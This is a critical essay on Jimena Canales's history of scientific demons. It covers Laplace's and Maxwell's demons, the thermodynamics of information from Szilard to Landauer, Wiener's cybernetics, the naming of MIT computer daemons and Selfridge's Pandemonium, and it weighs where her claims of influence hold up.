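# Jimena Canales on Maxwell's demon, cybernetics and computer daemons as ancestors of AI

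## What does Canales mean by a demon in science?

Jimena Canales is a Mexican-American historian of science who studies the imaginary beings that scientists call demons. She has a degree in engineering physics from the Tecnológico de Monterrey and a doctorate in the history of science from Harvard, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS). Her book *Bedeviled: A Shadow History of Demons in Science* (2020) opens with the question of how we got from early clockwork automata that imitated living things to artificial intelligence. Her answer is that scientists imagined demons with powers no person has, and these demons then served as blueprints for machines.

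Canales has made versions of this argument elsewhere, and they differ in strength. *Little Helpers* (Canales and Krajewski, 2012), an article written with the media scholar Markus Krajewski, treats demons mainly as servants who do hidden and menial work for a master. The essay *El demonio que inspiró la invención de las computadoras* ("The demon that inspired the invention of computers"; Canales, 2023) makes the plainly causal claim that the search for a demon led people to build calculating machines.

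In science, a demon is an imagined being with special abilities, which a scientist uses to test what a law of nature allows. It usually appears in a thought experiment, in which the scientist describes a situation and reasons out what would happen, without setting it up in a laboratory. In computing, a "daemon" is a program that runs in the background and acts when a condition is met, without a user's command.

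In Canales's history, the line of descent from demons to machines contains three kinds of link: influence, where one idea helped to cause another; naming, where one idea gave another its name; and analogy, where one idea merely resembles another. Claims of influence need much more evidence than claims of the other two kinds.

### A technical term with a religious past

Canales collects scientific writings that use the word "demon" and treats it as a technical term with its own history. In a video for the website Big Think, she starts with the dictionary entry for "demon", which includes scientific demons. She describes these as "little creatures that are concocted by scientists" who have run into something they do not understand. By her account, scientists do not believe in a demon when they first mention it, but they think it might be real and use it to look for a hole in their theories.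 Such demons might interest a historian of technology because someone can try to build a being that is possible.

Canales mostly asks what scientists and engineers did after imagining demons, whereas the philosopher Friedel Weinert, in his book on the demons of Laplace and Maxwell, asks what we can learn from them about determinism, the direction of time and free will.

She also claims that scientific demons no longer look like the demons of religion but do similar work. Canales and Krajewski begin with Georg Conrad Horst, a German church councillor who in 1821 defined demons as the medium behind phenomena "acting against the usual order of things". They then turn to the Greek *daimon*, a being between gods and mortals that carried communication between them. Greek writers also linked such beings with allotting and sorting. The demons of twentieth-century science have no horns and perhaps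 no weight or substance, and they work with information rather than by pushing and shoving as older demons did. In this account, both old and new demons sit at a point where a very small act has a very large effect, and they produce exceptions to the usual order.

In his 2026 column *Meet the demons*, the philosopher Robert Crease accepts much of this but adds that religious demons exploit human weaknesses to change people, while scientific demons exploit weaknesses in nature to change nature.

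The philosopher Michael Stuart (2023), in *Review of Bedeviled*, counts many uses of the word "demon" in the book. Some demons are the protagonists of thought experiments. Others are metaphors, as when the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compared a school system that preserves the social order to Maxwell's demon. Maurice Kendall's demon personifies chance, and other demons measure our ignorance or define a law by marking its exceptions. Stuart found it hard to see what unifies them and wished for a "periodic table of demons". Crease offers a rough start on one. His categories include "placeholder" demons, such as the collective motion of electrons that the physicist David Pines predicted and named, and that a team in Illinois detected in 2023. Pines's demon was an undiscovered phenomenon that nobody had to design anything to produce. Showing that a given demon served as a plan for a machine therefore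 requires evidence beyond the shared name.

### Entropy and the second law

Many of the demons in this history test the second law of thermodynamics. Under this law, heat flows from a hot body to a cold one beside it until both reach a temperature in between. The reverse does not happen, so a bowl of lukewarm water never separates into ice at one end and boiling water at the other.

Gas molecules that wander at random almost always end up spread out, because almost all their possible arrangements are spread out. Four molecules in a box, each in either the left or right half, can be arranged in 16 ways. Only one of these puts all four on the left, while six put two on each side. With 100 molecules, there is still only one arrangement with all of them on the left, but about 10²⁹ with fifty on each side.

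In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we observe (strictly, it is proportional to the logarithm of that number). A gas that fills a box evenly has high entropy, and a gas crowded into one half has low entropy. The same reasoning applies to heat if we count the ways energy can be shared among the molecules. The second law states that the entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, decrease. It can still decrease by chance, since four molecules in the box will all be in the left half about one time in sixteen.

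The law matters in practice because a heat engine needs a difference in temperature to run. Anyone who could restore that difference without doing work would have a free and endless supply of power. Canales and Krajewski point out that physicists often explained this in terms of money. Hermann von Helmholtz compared futile attempts to get around the law to creating money out of nothing, and Marian Smoluchowski associated perpetual motion with a "perpetual source of income". Maxwell's demon seems to provide such a free supply of power by sorting fast molecules from slow ones.

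### Laplace's demon

The simplest case in Canales's history involves no heat and no sorting. It is Laplace's demon, which only knows things and calculates.

Canales traces Laplace's demon to a 1773 technical article by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked readers to imagine an "intelligence" that grasps, at one instant, all the relations among the particles of the universe. Such an intelligence could work out their positions and motions at any time in the past or future. Laplace returned to the idea in 1814, in the introduction to his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, and this is the version people usually quote.

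Newton's laws of motion fix what each particle does next and what it must have done before. If the intelligence knew every force in nature and the state of every particle at one moment, and could analyze all these data mathematically, a single formula would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atoms. Nothing would be uncertain.

Laplace began his book on probability with an imaginary intelligence that has no ignorance and therefore no use for probability. He used it to explain that uncertainty lies in us. A molecule of air, he wrote, follows a path as definite as a planet's orbit, and the only difference between the two is our ignorance. We need probability for as long as we lack that intelligence's complete knowledge.

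Laplace then compared this intelligence with human science. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed some of the first automatic calculating machines, reprinted the passage in French in *Appendix Notes C and D* of one of his books. In it, Laplace says that the human mind, in the perfection it has given to astronomy, offers "une faible esquisse", a faint sketch, of such an intelligence. He adds that our efforts to find the truth bring us closer to that intelligence, though we will always remain infinitely far from it. These lines give Canales's reading some support, because they describe the intelligence as something that science moves toward. But they do not mention machines, and the progress Laplace had in mind came from mechanics, geometry and the theory of gravitation.

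Laplace did not write of a demon himself. Canales notes that the name "Laplace's demon" dates from the twentieth century, so a search for the word would miss both Laplace and his nineteenth-century readers. If his idea helped to bring about the computer in their time, it must have influenced people before it had that name.

### Did the demon inspire Babbage's engine?

Canales writes that the mathematician Mary Somerville published an English version of Laplace's treatise on celestial mechanics in 1831, and that it astonished, seduced and alarmed English readers, including Babbage. In her account, Babbage then quickly tried to build the Difference Engine, a machine "inspired" by Laplace's ideas.

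The English translation cannot have inspired the Difference Engine, because by 1831 Babbage had been working on the project for about ten years. The Museum of the History of Science's *Victorian computation* dates the idea to 1821. Babbage had a small working model in 1822, and the Astronomical Society gave him a gold medal for it soon afterward.

This does not rule out Laplace. Babbage quoted him in French, so he did not need a translation and may have known the passage about the intelligence when he began. But Canales's essay gives no evidence from those early years that he had it in mind, and he had a well-documented motive unrelated to an all-knowing being. Navigators and astronomers relied on printed tables of numbers, and the people who calculated and copied those tables made mistakes. In *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, Seth Bullock writes that the need to produce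 logarithm tables efficiently drove Babbage. The historian Lorraine Daston traces the idea of the engine to the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who had divided the making of logarithm tables among classes of workers. Babbage thought that the calculations of the lowest class "may almost be termed mechanical", which implies that a machine could do them.

The workings of the Difference Engine also show how far it was from the intelligence Laplace imagined, which solves the equations of motion for every atom. The machine used the method of differences, which turns the calculation of a table into repeated addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the one before. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. A machine can continue like this for as long as someone turns the handle. Babbage's design had seven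 columns of number wheels and could handle any formula with powers up to the sixth. Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that it could "do nothing but add". Astronomy connects the machine with Laplace's idea, since Laplace saw in that science a faint sketch of the intelligence he imagined, and Babbage wanted reliable tables for it.

Babbage later took up Laplace's idea in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), a work of natural theology, which argues about God from the evidence of nature. In its ninth chapter, *On the permanent Impression of our Words and Actions on the Globe*, he reasons that a spoken word sets air moving, that each atom passes the motion on to others, and that the motion never disappears. A being with unlimited command of mathematical analysis could follow every consequence of that first motion. It could also work backward. If the state of the air differed from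 its prediction, it would know that some new cause had acted, and could calculate when and where. Babbage cited Laplace in the notes and printed Laplace's passage about the intelligence in an appendix.

Canales ties this chapter more closely to computing than its text supports. She quotes the sentence beginning "Let us imagine a being" as Laplace's, but Babbage wrote it. She also describes the chapter as part of his account of calculating engines, but it never mentions them. Her most striking example is the *Adalia*, a slave ship carrying 409 captives. Its captain threw more than 150 of them into the sea in 1837 while trying to escape capture. She reads Babbage as hoping that new technology might make it possible to solve such crimes. In the chapter, however, the murderer of a slave faces the evidence at the Last Judgment, "the last great day of human account", and Babbage describes no machine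 for convicting him.

Elsewhere in the treatise Babbage does connect his engine with the laws of nature, but he says the engine influenced his view of those laws, rather than the reverse. In the part of the second chapter reprinted as *Excerpt from the Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (2010), he writes that his views on the extent of those laws "were greatly enlarged by considering" the engine. He could set a calculating engine to follow one rule for a very long time and then make a planned switch to another. He suggests that a miracle might be a switch of this kind, which God had arranged in advance.

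Babbage knew of Laplace's intelligence by 1837 and used it in an argument about nature and guilt. Canales infers that it moved him to build the Difference Engine, but the order of events she gives is wrong. A similar claim about the Analytical Engine, the far more general machine he was designing by the mid-1830s, would fit the dates, but it would still need a document in which Babbage connects that machine to Laplace's intelligence.

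### Lovelace's doubt

Canales's claims about the people around Babbage are better supported. Somerville, who had translated Laplace into English, also tutored the young Ada Lovelace, and recalled that they often visited Babbage while he was making his machines. Lovelace had met him in June 1833, according to Stephen Wolfram's *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*, and her mother called the piece of the Difference Engine he showed them a "thinking machine". So at least some people in this circle knew both Laplace's mathematics and the engines, and were already wondering whether a machine could think.

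Lovelace gave her own answer ten years later. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea had published an account of the Analytical Engine in French in 1842, and in 1843 she published an English translation with long notes. The new machine was designed to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns in a Jacquard loom, would determine which operations it carried out and in what order. Lovelace wrote that its powers were "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis itself". She thought that it might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

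That is probably the closest these engines came to Laplace's intelligence, which also needed analysis to turn data into predictions. This is an analogy, though, and Lovelace described a limit that Laplace's intelligence did not have. In her last note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, she warns against "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

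Canales reports this doubt but adds that Lovelace was amazed at the possibility of a "thinking or reasoning machine". The phrase comes from a drier sentence about how new the Analytical Engine was. Lovelace remarked that she knew of no record of anyone proposing such an engine as a practical possibility, any more than a machine that thinks or reasons. Her practical worry was about the people who would prepare the instructions, since she conceded that even if the mechanism never made an error, "the cards may give it wrong orders".

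## How did Maxwell's demon become a question about information and control?

In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that sees only the molecules that come near it but can act on what it sees. Laplace's intelligence knows far more, but it only calculates. Later physicists asked how much energy the knowledge of Maxwell's being requires, and their answers connected the study of heat to the study of information.

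### A pointsman for molecules

In Maxwell's thought experiment, a wall divides a box of gas, at the same temperature throughout, into chambers A and B. The molecules on both sides have the same average speed, but at any moment some move much faster than average and some much slower. The wall has a small door, and a being beside it can see each molecule coming. The being lets fast molecules pass from A into B and slow ones from B into A, and keeps the door shut against all the others. After many such decisions B is hot and A is cold, although the being has only opened and closed a door.

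In a letter of 1870 Maxwell wrote that this happens "only by the intelligent action of a mere guiding agent". He compared the being to a railway pointsman, who sends the express along one line and the goods train along another. In *The Pointsman*, the historian Matthew Stanley (2008) writes that a pointsman might pull two thousand levers in a twelve-hour shift. The rails, however, bear the thrust that turns the train. Maxwell had used the same comparison in 1862 to explain how a soul might guide a body without supplying energy. He was a devout evangelical Christian who wanted to keep room for free will in a world of physical laws, and Stanley reads the pointsman as his warning against purely material explanations.

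Maxwell therefore first modeled the demon on a worker with a will of his own. But he also described it as a "valve", as Canales and Krajewski note, and a valve needs no will or intelligence.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, established the name "demon". In *The Kinetic Theory of the Dissipation of Energy* (1874), he imagined an army of "intelligent demons", each armed with a "molecular cricket bat" and guarding a small patch of the boundary between two bodies of gas, A and B. Depending on their orders, the demons either keep a hot gas and a cold gas from evening out or create a difference in a gas that starts out uniform. Each demon lets a hundred molecules pass from A to B and a larger number with less total energy pass from B to A, so that A grows colder and denser. In a footnote, Thomson defined a demon as an intelligent being with free will, and with senses and touch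 fine enough to observe and influence single molecules. He attributed this use of the word to Maxwell, though Canales and Krajewski credit Thomson with the name.

Without demons, such sorting is possible but extremely unlikely. Thomson imagined a jar holding two trillion molecules of oxygen and eight trillion of nitrogen, and asked how likely it was that one particular fifth of the jar would contain all the oxygen and no nitrogen. The odds against it are a number with about 2.17 trillion digits. People have to rely on odds like these because, as Maxwell put it, no one had found a practical way of tracing the path of a molecule. The demon can trace one, and its advantage over us is what it knows and how precisely it can act.

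### Szilard's one-molecule engine

An "exorcism" is physicists' joking name for an argument that a demon cannot do what it seems to do. Marian Smoluchowski gave an early one for a demon that was only a mechanism. The philosopher John Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, describes it as a trapdoor on a light spring, which fast molecules can push open from left to right but no molecule can open from the other side. But a door light enough for a molecule to move also has thermal motion of its own, so it flaps about and lets molecules through both ways.

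In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard considered a demon that has to find out where a molecule is. He reduced the gas to a single molecule in a chamber whose surroundings stay at a constant temperature. The demon slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half, and then finds out which half. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight by pushing the partition toward the empty side. As it does so, the molecule draws heat from the surroundings. The demon then puts everything back in place and starts again.

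We can calculate how much work each cycle yields. A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from half the chamber to the whole of it, gives

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon would need about 34 million billion cycles to lift a one-gram weight by one centimeter. But even one cycle would break the second law, because it would turn heat entirely into work and lower the total entropy by k ln 2.

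The demon has to know which side the molecule is on. If it guessed, it would attach the weight the wrong way half the time and gain nothing on average. Szilard concluded that finding out must create at least k ln 2 of entropy, which cancels the gain.

### Light and memory

Szilard argued that measurement produces entropy, and in 1949 the physicist Léon Brillouin gave a physical reason. He pointed out that a demon inside a box at one constant temperature cannot see. Every surface in the box glows at the same temperature, so radiation arrives equally from all directions and no molecule stands out. The demon needs a torch whose light it can distinguish from the glow. A particle of light with energy above kT adds more than k of entropy when the gas or the demon absorbs it. With the one bit it has learned, the demon can reduce entropy by at most k ln 2, or 0.69k, so total entropy still rises.

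Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, who both worked at IBM, attributed the demon's unavoidable entropy increase to erasing its memory rather than to measurement. They argued that the demon can, in principle, copy the molecule's position into a blank memory without creating entropy. But the memory then holds either a 0 or a 1, and the demon must clear it before the next cycle. Clearing reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so the demon must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is all the work it gained. A demon with a very large memory could delay clearing it but would eventually run out of blank space. Canales and Krajewski mention that Oliver Penrose had made a similar argument about storage in 1970.

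### Shannon's entropy and Wiener's

The word "bit" comes from a different line of work. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a measure of how uncertain we are about a message before it arrives:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible message, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. The entropy of a gas in thermal equilibrium has a formula of the same form, S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in which pᵢ is the probability of each microscopic state. If we treat the two quantities as the same, one bit equals k ln 2, the same amount as in Szilard's engine.

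The American mathematician Norbert Wiener reached a similar measure at about the same time, while working on how to separate messages from noise in electrical filters. But Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), gave it the opposite sign. For a quantity x with probability density f(x), he defined the amount of information as

∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

If we know only that a number lies between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0. If a measurement then narrows the range to an interval one-eighth as wide, f equals 8 inside that interval and the formula gives 3, so we have gained three bits. For Wiener, information measures how organized a system is and entropy measures how disorganized it is, and "the one is simply the negative of the other".

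Both conventions give the same answer about how much we learn, but they encourage different attitudes to entropy. In Shannon's sense, a source with higher entropy produces more information, whereas Wiener treated entropy as a loss. Fenwick McKelvey, in *Internet Daemons*, sees this as a lasting disagreement about whether communication systems should welcome disorder or keep it out. Wiener's version suits the demon well, because the demon takes in information and uses it to reduce entropy. Wiener also found a version of the second law in communication engineering, where processing a message can never, on average, add information to it.

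### Is the connection real?

Norton thinks all this rests on a coincidence between two formulas. The expression p log p measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, much as a variance does, and it can turn up in unrelated subjects. In a gas, the probabilities describe a molecule that wanders through all its possible states, whereas in a memory device they describe our ignorance of a molecule that must stay where it is for the device to remember anything.

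He also complains that the informational exorcisms disagree about which step produces the compensating entropy, and that they do not cover demons such as Smoluchowski's trapdoor, which fails without gathering or erasing information. Norton offers a more general argument based on Liouville's theorem in mechanics. We can represent a set of possible arrangements of a closed system's particles and their motions as a region in an abstract space, and by the theorem, the volume of that region never changes as the system evolves. If entropy depends on that volume, no process can lower the entropy of a closed system that includes the demon. This rules out any mechanical demon, though perhaps not a being with free will of the kind Thomson defined.

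Norton also argues from fluctuations, the random thermal motions that can undo any step a molecule-sized machine takes. To make a step 20 times as likely to be complete as to have slipped back, the machine must create k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy. Szilard's demon is supposed to reduce entropy by only 0.69k over a whole cycle of many steps.

Bennett had replied to similar criticism in 2003. He conceded that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but maintained that it still helps explain why the demon fails. On this view, the dispute is partly about what makes a good explanation, since both sides agree that no demon can beat the second law. The defenders have not settled on one account either. A description of recent research from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, still attributes the demon's failure to measuring the molecules, a view that Landauer and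 Bennett rejected.

Norton's general argument seems to me the simpler explanation of why a mechanical demon must fail. It weakens Canales's history less than it might appear to, because scientists can build on a connection even if it isn't fundamental. Szilard, Brillouin and Wiener are all on record as using the demon to think about information.

### The thermostat and the signalman

Wiener named his new field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat, for example, increases the flow of fuel when the house is colder than the chosen temperature and cuts it when the house becomes too warm, without anyone having to intervene.

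Feedback can also go wrong, as when a badly designed thermostat corrects too much and sends the temperature swinging up and down. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything like this happened to people. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, a condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum. A patient who reaches for a cigarette swings past it, then back too far, repeatedly. Wiener and Bigelow took this as important evidence that the nervous system also uses feedback to control movement.

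Wiener, like Maxwell, used a railwayman as an example. Maxwell's pointsman has "perfectly acting switches", but Wiener's signalman cannot assume that his switches have moved, because they may have frozen, so an indicator in his tower shows each switch's actual position. Maxwell's demon observes molecules before it acts but does not have to check the result. Thomson came closer to feedback in 1874. When his demons exchanged molecules in batches of a hundred, they had to correct any error in energy or momentum in the next batch.

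But this is only a resemblance. Wiener traced the theory of feedback to another work by Maxwell, an 1868 article on governors, the devices that keep a steam engine at a steady speed. In James Watt's design, two balls on a spinning shaft swing outward as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valves. Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman", partly in honor of that article, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word. He chose as the "patron saint" of cybernetics the philosopher Leibniz, who had imagined a calculus of reasoning and worked on calculating machines. Wiener therefore used the demon to help explain information and entropy, but traced control and computing machines to other sources.

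### Demons that work for a while

By Wiener's time the demon could be a machine. In his version of the thought experiment, the gatekeeper is "either an anthropomorphic demon or a minute mechanism". He accepted that no such gatekeeper could work forever in a system at equilibrium, but he thought physicists who simply dismissed it would miss a chance to learn something.

The demon needs information about each molecule, and some physical signal, such as light, has to carry it. For a time the energy in these signals may matter much less than the information. But quantum mechanics sets a minimum disturbance for any observation, so the demon and the gas always exchange some energy. Eventually the demon takes on the random motion of its surroundings. It falls into what Wiener, borrowing from Leibniz, called "a certain vertigo", and can no longer perceive clearly enough to sort the molecules.

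This may take a long time, and the demon works until then. Wiener called such a demon "metastable", which describes a state that can last long but isn't permanent, like that of a ball in a shallow dip on a hillside. He saw "no reason to suppose that metastable demons do not in fact exist".

In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of a book for general readers, Wiener explains the same point through light. The demon can see only while the light in the box is out of equilibrium with the gas. Collisions between the light and the molecules gradually bring the two into equilibrium, so the demon needs fresh light from outside to keep working. Living things on Earth receive such light, because the matter around them is at perhaps 50 or 60 degrees Fahrenheit while their light comes from a sun at many thousands of degrees. Plants use that light to build starch from water and carbon dioxide, which causes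 an enormous local drop in entropy.

Wiener's example of a metastable demon was the enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in a living thing. He suggested that, until it breaks down, an enzyme might reduce entropy by some process equivalent to sorting fast particles from slow ones. The example is weak because, as Wiener himself points out, catalysts such as enzymes change how fast a reaction runs but not the equilibrium it reaches. An enzyme needs an outside source of energy to keep its surroundings away from equilibrium. The idea is still discussed. Chemistry World's *Maxwell's demon might lurk in enzyme behaviour* describes experiments in which enzymes seem to spread through a liquid faster while they are active. This effect is disputed, but it might help living systems resist equilibrium locally.

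Canales and Krajewski describe Wiener's remark about metastable demons as expressing his "belief in demons". That is true only in a limited sense, since his demons obey the second law of thermodynamics and wear out. Canales later used Wiener's phrase in a chapter title in *Bedeviled*, "Cybernetic Metastable Demons".

In *Progress and Entropy*, Wiener also calls disorganization the scientist's "arch enemy" and asks what sort of devil it is. A Manichaean devil, named after a religion that saw the world as a battle between good and evil powers, plots against us, bluffing and changing its tactics if we begin to understand them. An Augustinian devil, named after the Christian theologian, is only the absence of order. It may be hard to understand, but it will not change its behavior to confuse us. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, so a physicist can take years over a problem, while a chess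 player may lose by a single mistake. He warned that scientists who are used to an honest opponent are easily fooled in war and politics.

Maxwell's demon is the opposite of this devil because it creates order. Canales and Krajewski do not use this contrast in their article.

### From servant to thermostat

Canales and Krajewski picture the demon as a servant whose small acts have large effects, and they use opening and closing windows as an example. In nineteenth-century bourgeois households the master handed this job to a servant, and by Wiener's time people had handed temperature control to the thermostat. They connect this with Brillouin's remark that people open windows in hot weather and close them in cold.

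This is persuasive as a history of who does the work, but it is misleading as physics, because Canales and Krajewski treat such actions as exceptions to the second law. Opening a window uses a temperature difference that already exists between the room and the street, and a thermostat controls a furnace that burns fuel, whereas Maxwell's demon starts with neither a temperature difference nor fuel.

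Each generation imagined the demon using the science and technology of its time. Maxwell, in the age of steam, gave it a valve. Szilard had it read the position of a pointer, and in the following decades it usually carried a torch. In 1961, at IBM, Landauer thought about it in terms of magnetic core memory. Bennett used magnetic tape in 1973 and also compared it to RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies genetic information. A year later Richard Laing treated it as a computing automaton. By then programmers at MIT had borrowed its name for programs that ran in the background.

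Canales and Krajewski conclude that these changes make the exorcisms impossible to judge against one another. I think this goes too far, since Szilard's and Bennett's exorcisms can both be tested on the same one-molecule engine, where they disagree about which step creates the entropy. But Canales and Krajewski's list is good evidence that machines shaped the demon in these cases, because valves, torches and magnetic memories existed before physicists gave them to it. Canales's later essay describes influence in the other direction, with the demon inspiring the machines.

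Stephen Whitelam of Berkeley Lab has since given the demon's role to a neural network, a program that learns from examples or from trial and error. In computer simulations, he trained one to move a microscopic bead through water with as little work as possible. Water molecules constantly jostle the bead, and the network learned to use measurements of this jostling to choose the best moment to move it. Whitelam applied the same method to a magnetic bit, and the network learned to switch it between 0 and 1 while absorbing heat from the surroundings. He suggests that a computer might one day cool down as it runs, provided the heat goes elsewhere in the building.

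## Do computer daemons descend from Maxwell's demon?

In the early 1960s, programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began calling some of their programs "daemons". They were building the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which let many people at different terminals use one large computer at the same time. Some chores on such a machine, like copying everybody's files to tape, were not any one user's job, so the programmers wrote programs that ran on their own to do them. Canales and Krajewski present the name as a reference to Maxwell's demon. They are probably right, but the name is little evidence of where the programs themselves came from.

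### How a daemon works

Anyone who has mistyped an email address has probably received a reply from MAILER-DAEMON. Suppose Ann gets one letter of a colleague's address wrong. Her message triggers a program that has been running idle on the mail server, waiting for mail. The program looks for the address in its list of mailboxes, and if it finds a match, it stores the message there and goes back to waiting. This time there is no match, so it sends Ann a notice that explains the failure and usually includes her message. The notice has an empty return address so that it won't trigger a second notice if it can't be delivered. Otherwise, two servers could go on exchanging notices indefinitely.

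The entry *daemon* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines a daemon partly as a program that users never start themselves and need not know exists. In its example, programs put files in a special directory and the daemon prints them, so the programs don't have to compete for the printer.

Some daemons wait for a signal, as the mail program does, while others check for work at intervals. Beebe (2018), in *daemons are not to be exorcised*, quotes a 1983 description of a printer daemon that periodically checks its directory, prints any file it finds and then deletes the file.

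A computer daemon resembles Maxwell's demon in that both stay in one place, check something about whatever arrives, and take a small action that depends on the result. But a daemon uses electricity and gives off heat like any other running program, so it doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics.

### Where the name came from

The main evidence that computer daemons were named after Maxwell's demon is a letter from Fernando Corbató, who had led the CTSS team. In Steinberg and Corbato's *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002), the newspaper columnist Richard Steinberg asks him where the word came from. Steinberg had gathered that the team first used it in 1963, for a program that backed up files to tape, and that it stood for "Disk And Executive MONitor". Corbató agreed about the date but had never heard of the acronym. He wrote that Maxwell's demon had inspired the word, and mentioned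 his own background in physics.

Corbató gave this explanation from memory, almost forty years after the events, but Canales and Krajewski introduce it with the date 1963, as if he had given it then. He had read a web column about the word, which he recommended to Steinberg. Its writers had guessed that the word came from Maxwell's demon because of the resemblance, and admitted that they had no hard evidence. The column may have influenced his memory.

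Jerome Saltzer, who also worked on the system, gave an earlier account that doesn't mention Maxwell. He wrote in 1988 that the word came from Mick Bailey, a British programmer on the CTSS staff. Van Vleck's *Glossary of Multics acronyms and terms* reproduces the note. Bailey quoted the Oxford English Dictionary to support both the word's meaning and its spelling, and the debate over whether to simplify it to "demon" lasted about thirty seconds. After Corbató's letter, the web column reported that Saltzer had confirmed the Maxwell explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since Bailey may have had Maxwell in mind, or Corbató, as a physicist, may have understood the word that way.

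Canales and Krajewski also quote a second explanation, from Evi Nemeth's *Unix System Administration Handbook* (1989). Nemeth compared the daemon to the personal spirit of the ancient Greeks, which was something like a guardian angel and had no particular bias toward good or evil. This explains why the old spelling suits a helpful program, and Bailey may have found the same meaning in his dictionary. But Nemeth was explaining the word, not reporting how anyone at MIT chose it.

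The acronym has the weakest support. Corbató did not recognize it, and Bailey would have had little need for a dictionary to defend the spelling if the word were an abbreviation. The Jargon File traced the word to mythology in the 1996 text that Beebe quotes and to Maxwell's demon in a later version, but both describe the acronym as invented after the word.

Of the explanations that Canales and Krajewski give, Maxwell's demon has the best evidence, because two people who worked on the system support it. A document from the time would be stronger evidence, and Saltzer thought that a memo of 1962 or 1963 had first used the word. MIT CSAIL's *CTSS Documents* (2016) collects the system's surviving papers, including staff notes from September 1963 onward and the listing of a program named DAEMON, which helped to set up the machine. Anthony (2018), in *FORTRAN*, quotes a fellow member of a Unix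 history mailing list who remembered an early footnote explaining the term but could not find it.

Even if such a document turned up and mentioned Maxwell, the link would probably still be only in the name. In Saltzer's account, the team had worked out that programs of this kind would solve several of its problems just before it looked for a name for them. This counts against a stronger claim in McKelvey's history of the internet. Michalis (2019), in *Fenwick McKelvey, Internet Daemons*, summarizes the claim as being that Maxwell's thought experiment inspired the infrastructures of early computing, and that MIT's computer scientists turned the demon from a concept into a reality and changed the spelling to indicate this. Saltzer remembered a simpler reason for the spelling, which was that Bailey could find it in the dictionary.

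### Selfridge's shouting demons

Computing had another kind of demon before CTSS. In 1958 Oliver Selfridge, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented Pandemonium, a design for recognizing patterns. People have since mixed up the two kinds. In *Source of "daemon"*, the Usenet poster PAAAAAR (1987) thought that the computing term came from Selfridge's paper. The dates are consistent with this, but neither Corbató nor Saltzer mentioned him. The Oxford English Dictionary records that some people distinguish a "daemon", a program on an operating system, from a "demon", a portion of a program. Selfridge's demons are of the second kind.

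In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) wanted a process that could improve itself at recognition tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance. His example was a typewriter that takes dictation, which many had tried and failed to build. He proposed having many simple units work in parallel, which he thought was often easier and more natural than working step by step. He also pointed out that a collection of nearly independent parts is easier to modify than a machine in which everything affects everything else.

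The units form four layers:

- Data demons hold the input, such as the image of a letter, and pass it on.
- Computational demons each measure one feature of it.
- Cognitive demons each stand for one possible answer. Each multiplies the measurements by its own weights and adds up the results.
- A single decision demon picks the answer whose cognitive demon "shouts" loudest, which means the one with the highest total.

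In an invented example, the only possible answers are H and A. Three computational demons count vertical, horizontal and slanted strokes. The H demon gives these counts weights of 2, 1 and −1, and the A demon gives them −1, 1 and 2. A neat H has two vertical strokes and one horizontal, so the H demon's total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the A demon's is −2 + 1 = −1, and the decision demon picks H. If a carelessly written H has one leaning upright, it has one stroke of each type, so both demons total 2 and the decision demon can't tell which letter it is.

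| Letter | Vertical, horizontal, slanted strokes | H demon | A demon | A demon after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat H | 2, 1, 0 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Neat A | 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Careless H | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the original weights, the careless H produces a tie. The last column shows that changing the A demon's weight for vertical strokes from −1 to −2 removes the tie, and the two neat letters are still identified correctly.

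Selfridge's system had to find such changes by itself, using a method called hill climbing. It makes a small change to the weights, tests the new weights on examples that a person has labeled with the right answers, and keeps the change if the score improves. The name comes from picturing a walker in fog who always steps uphill, and who may therefore end up on a minor hill. The method can similarly get stuck with weights that no small change will improve, even though much better ones exist.

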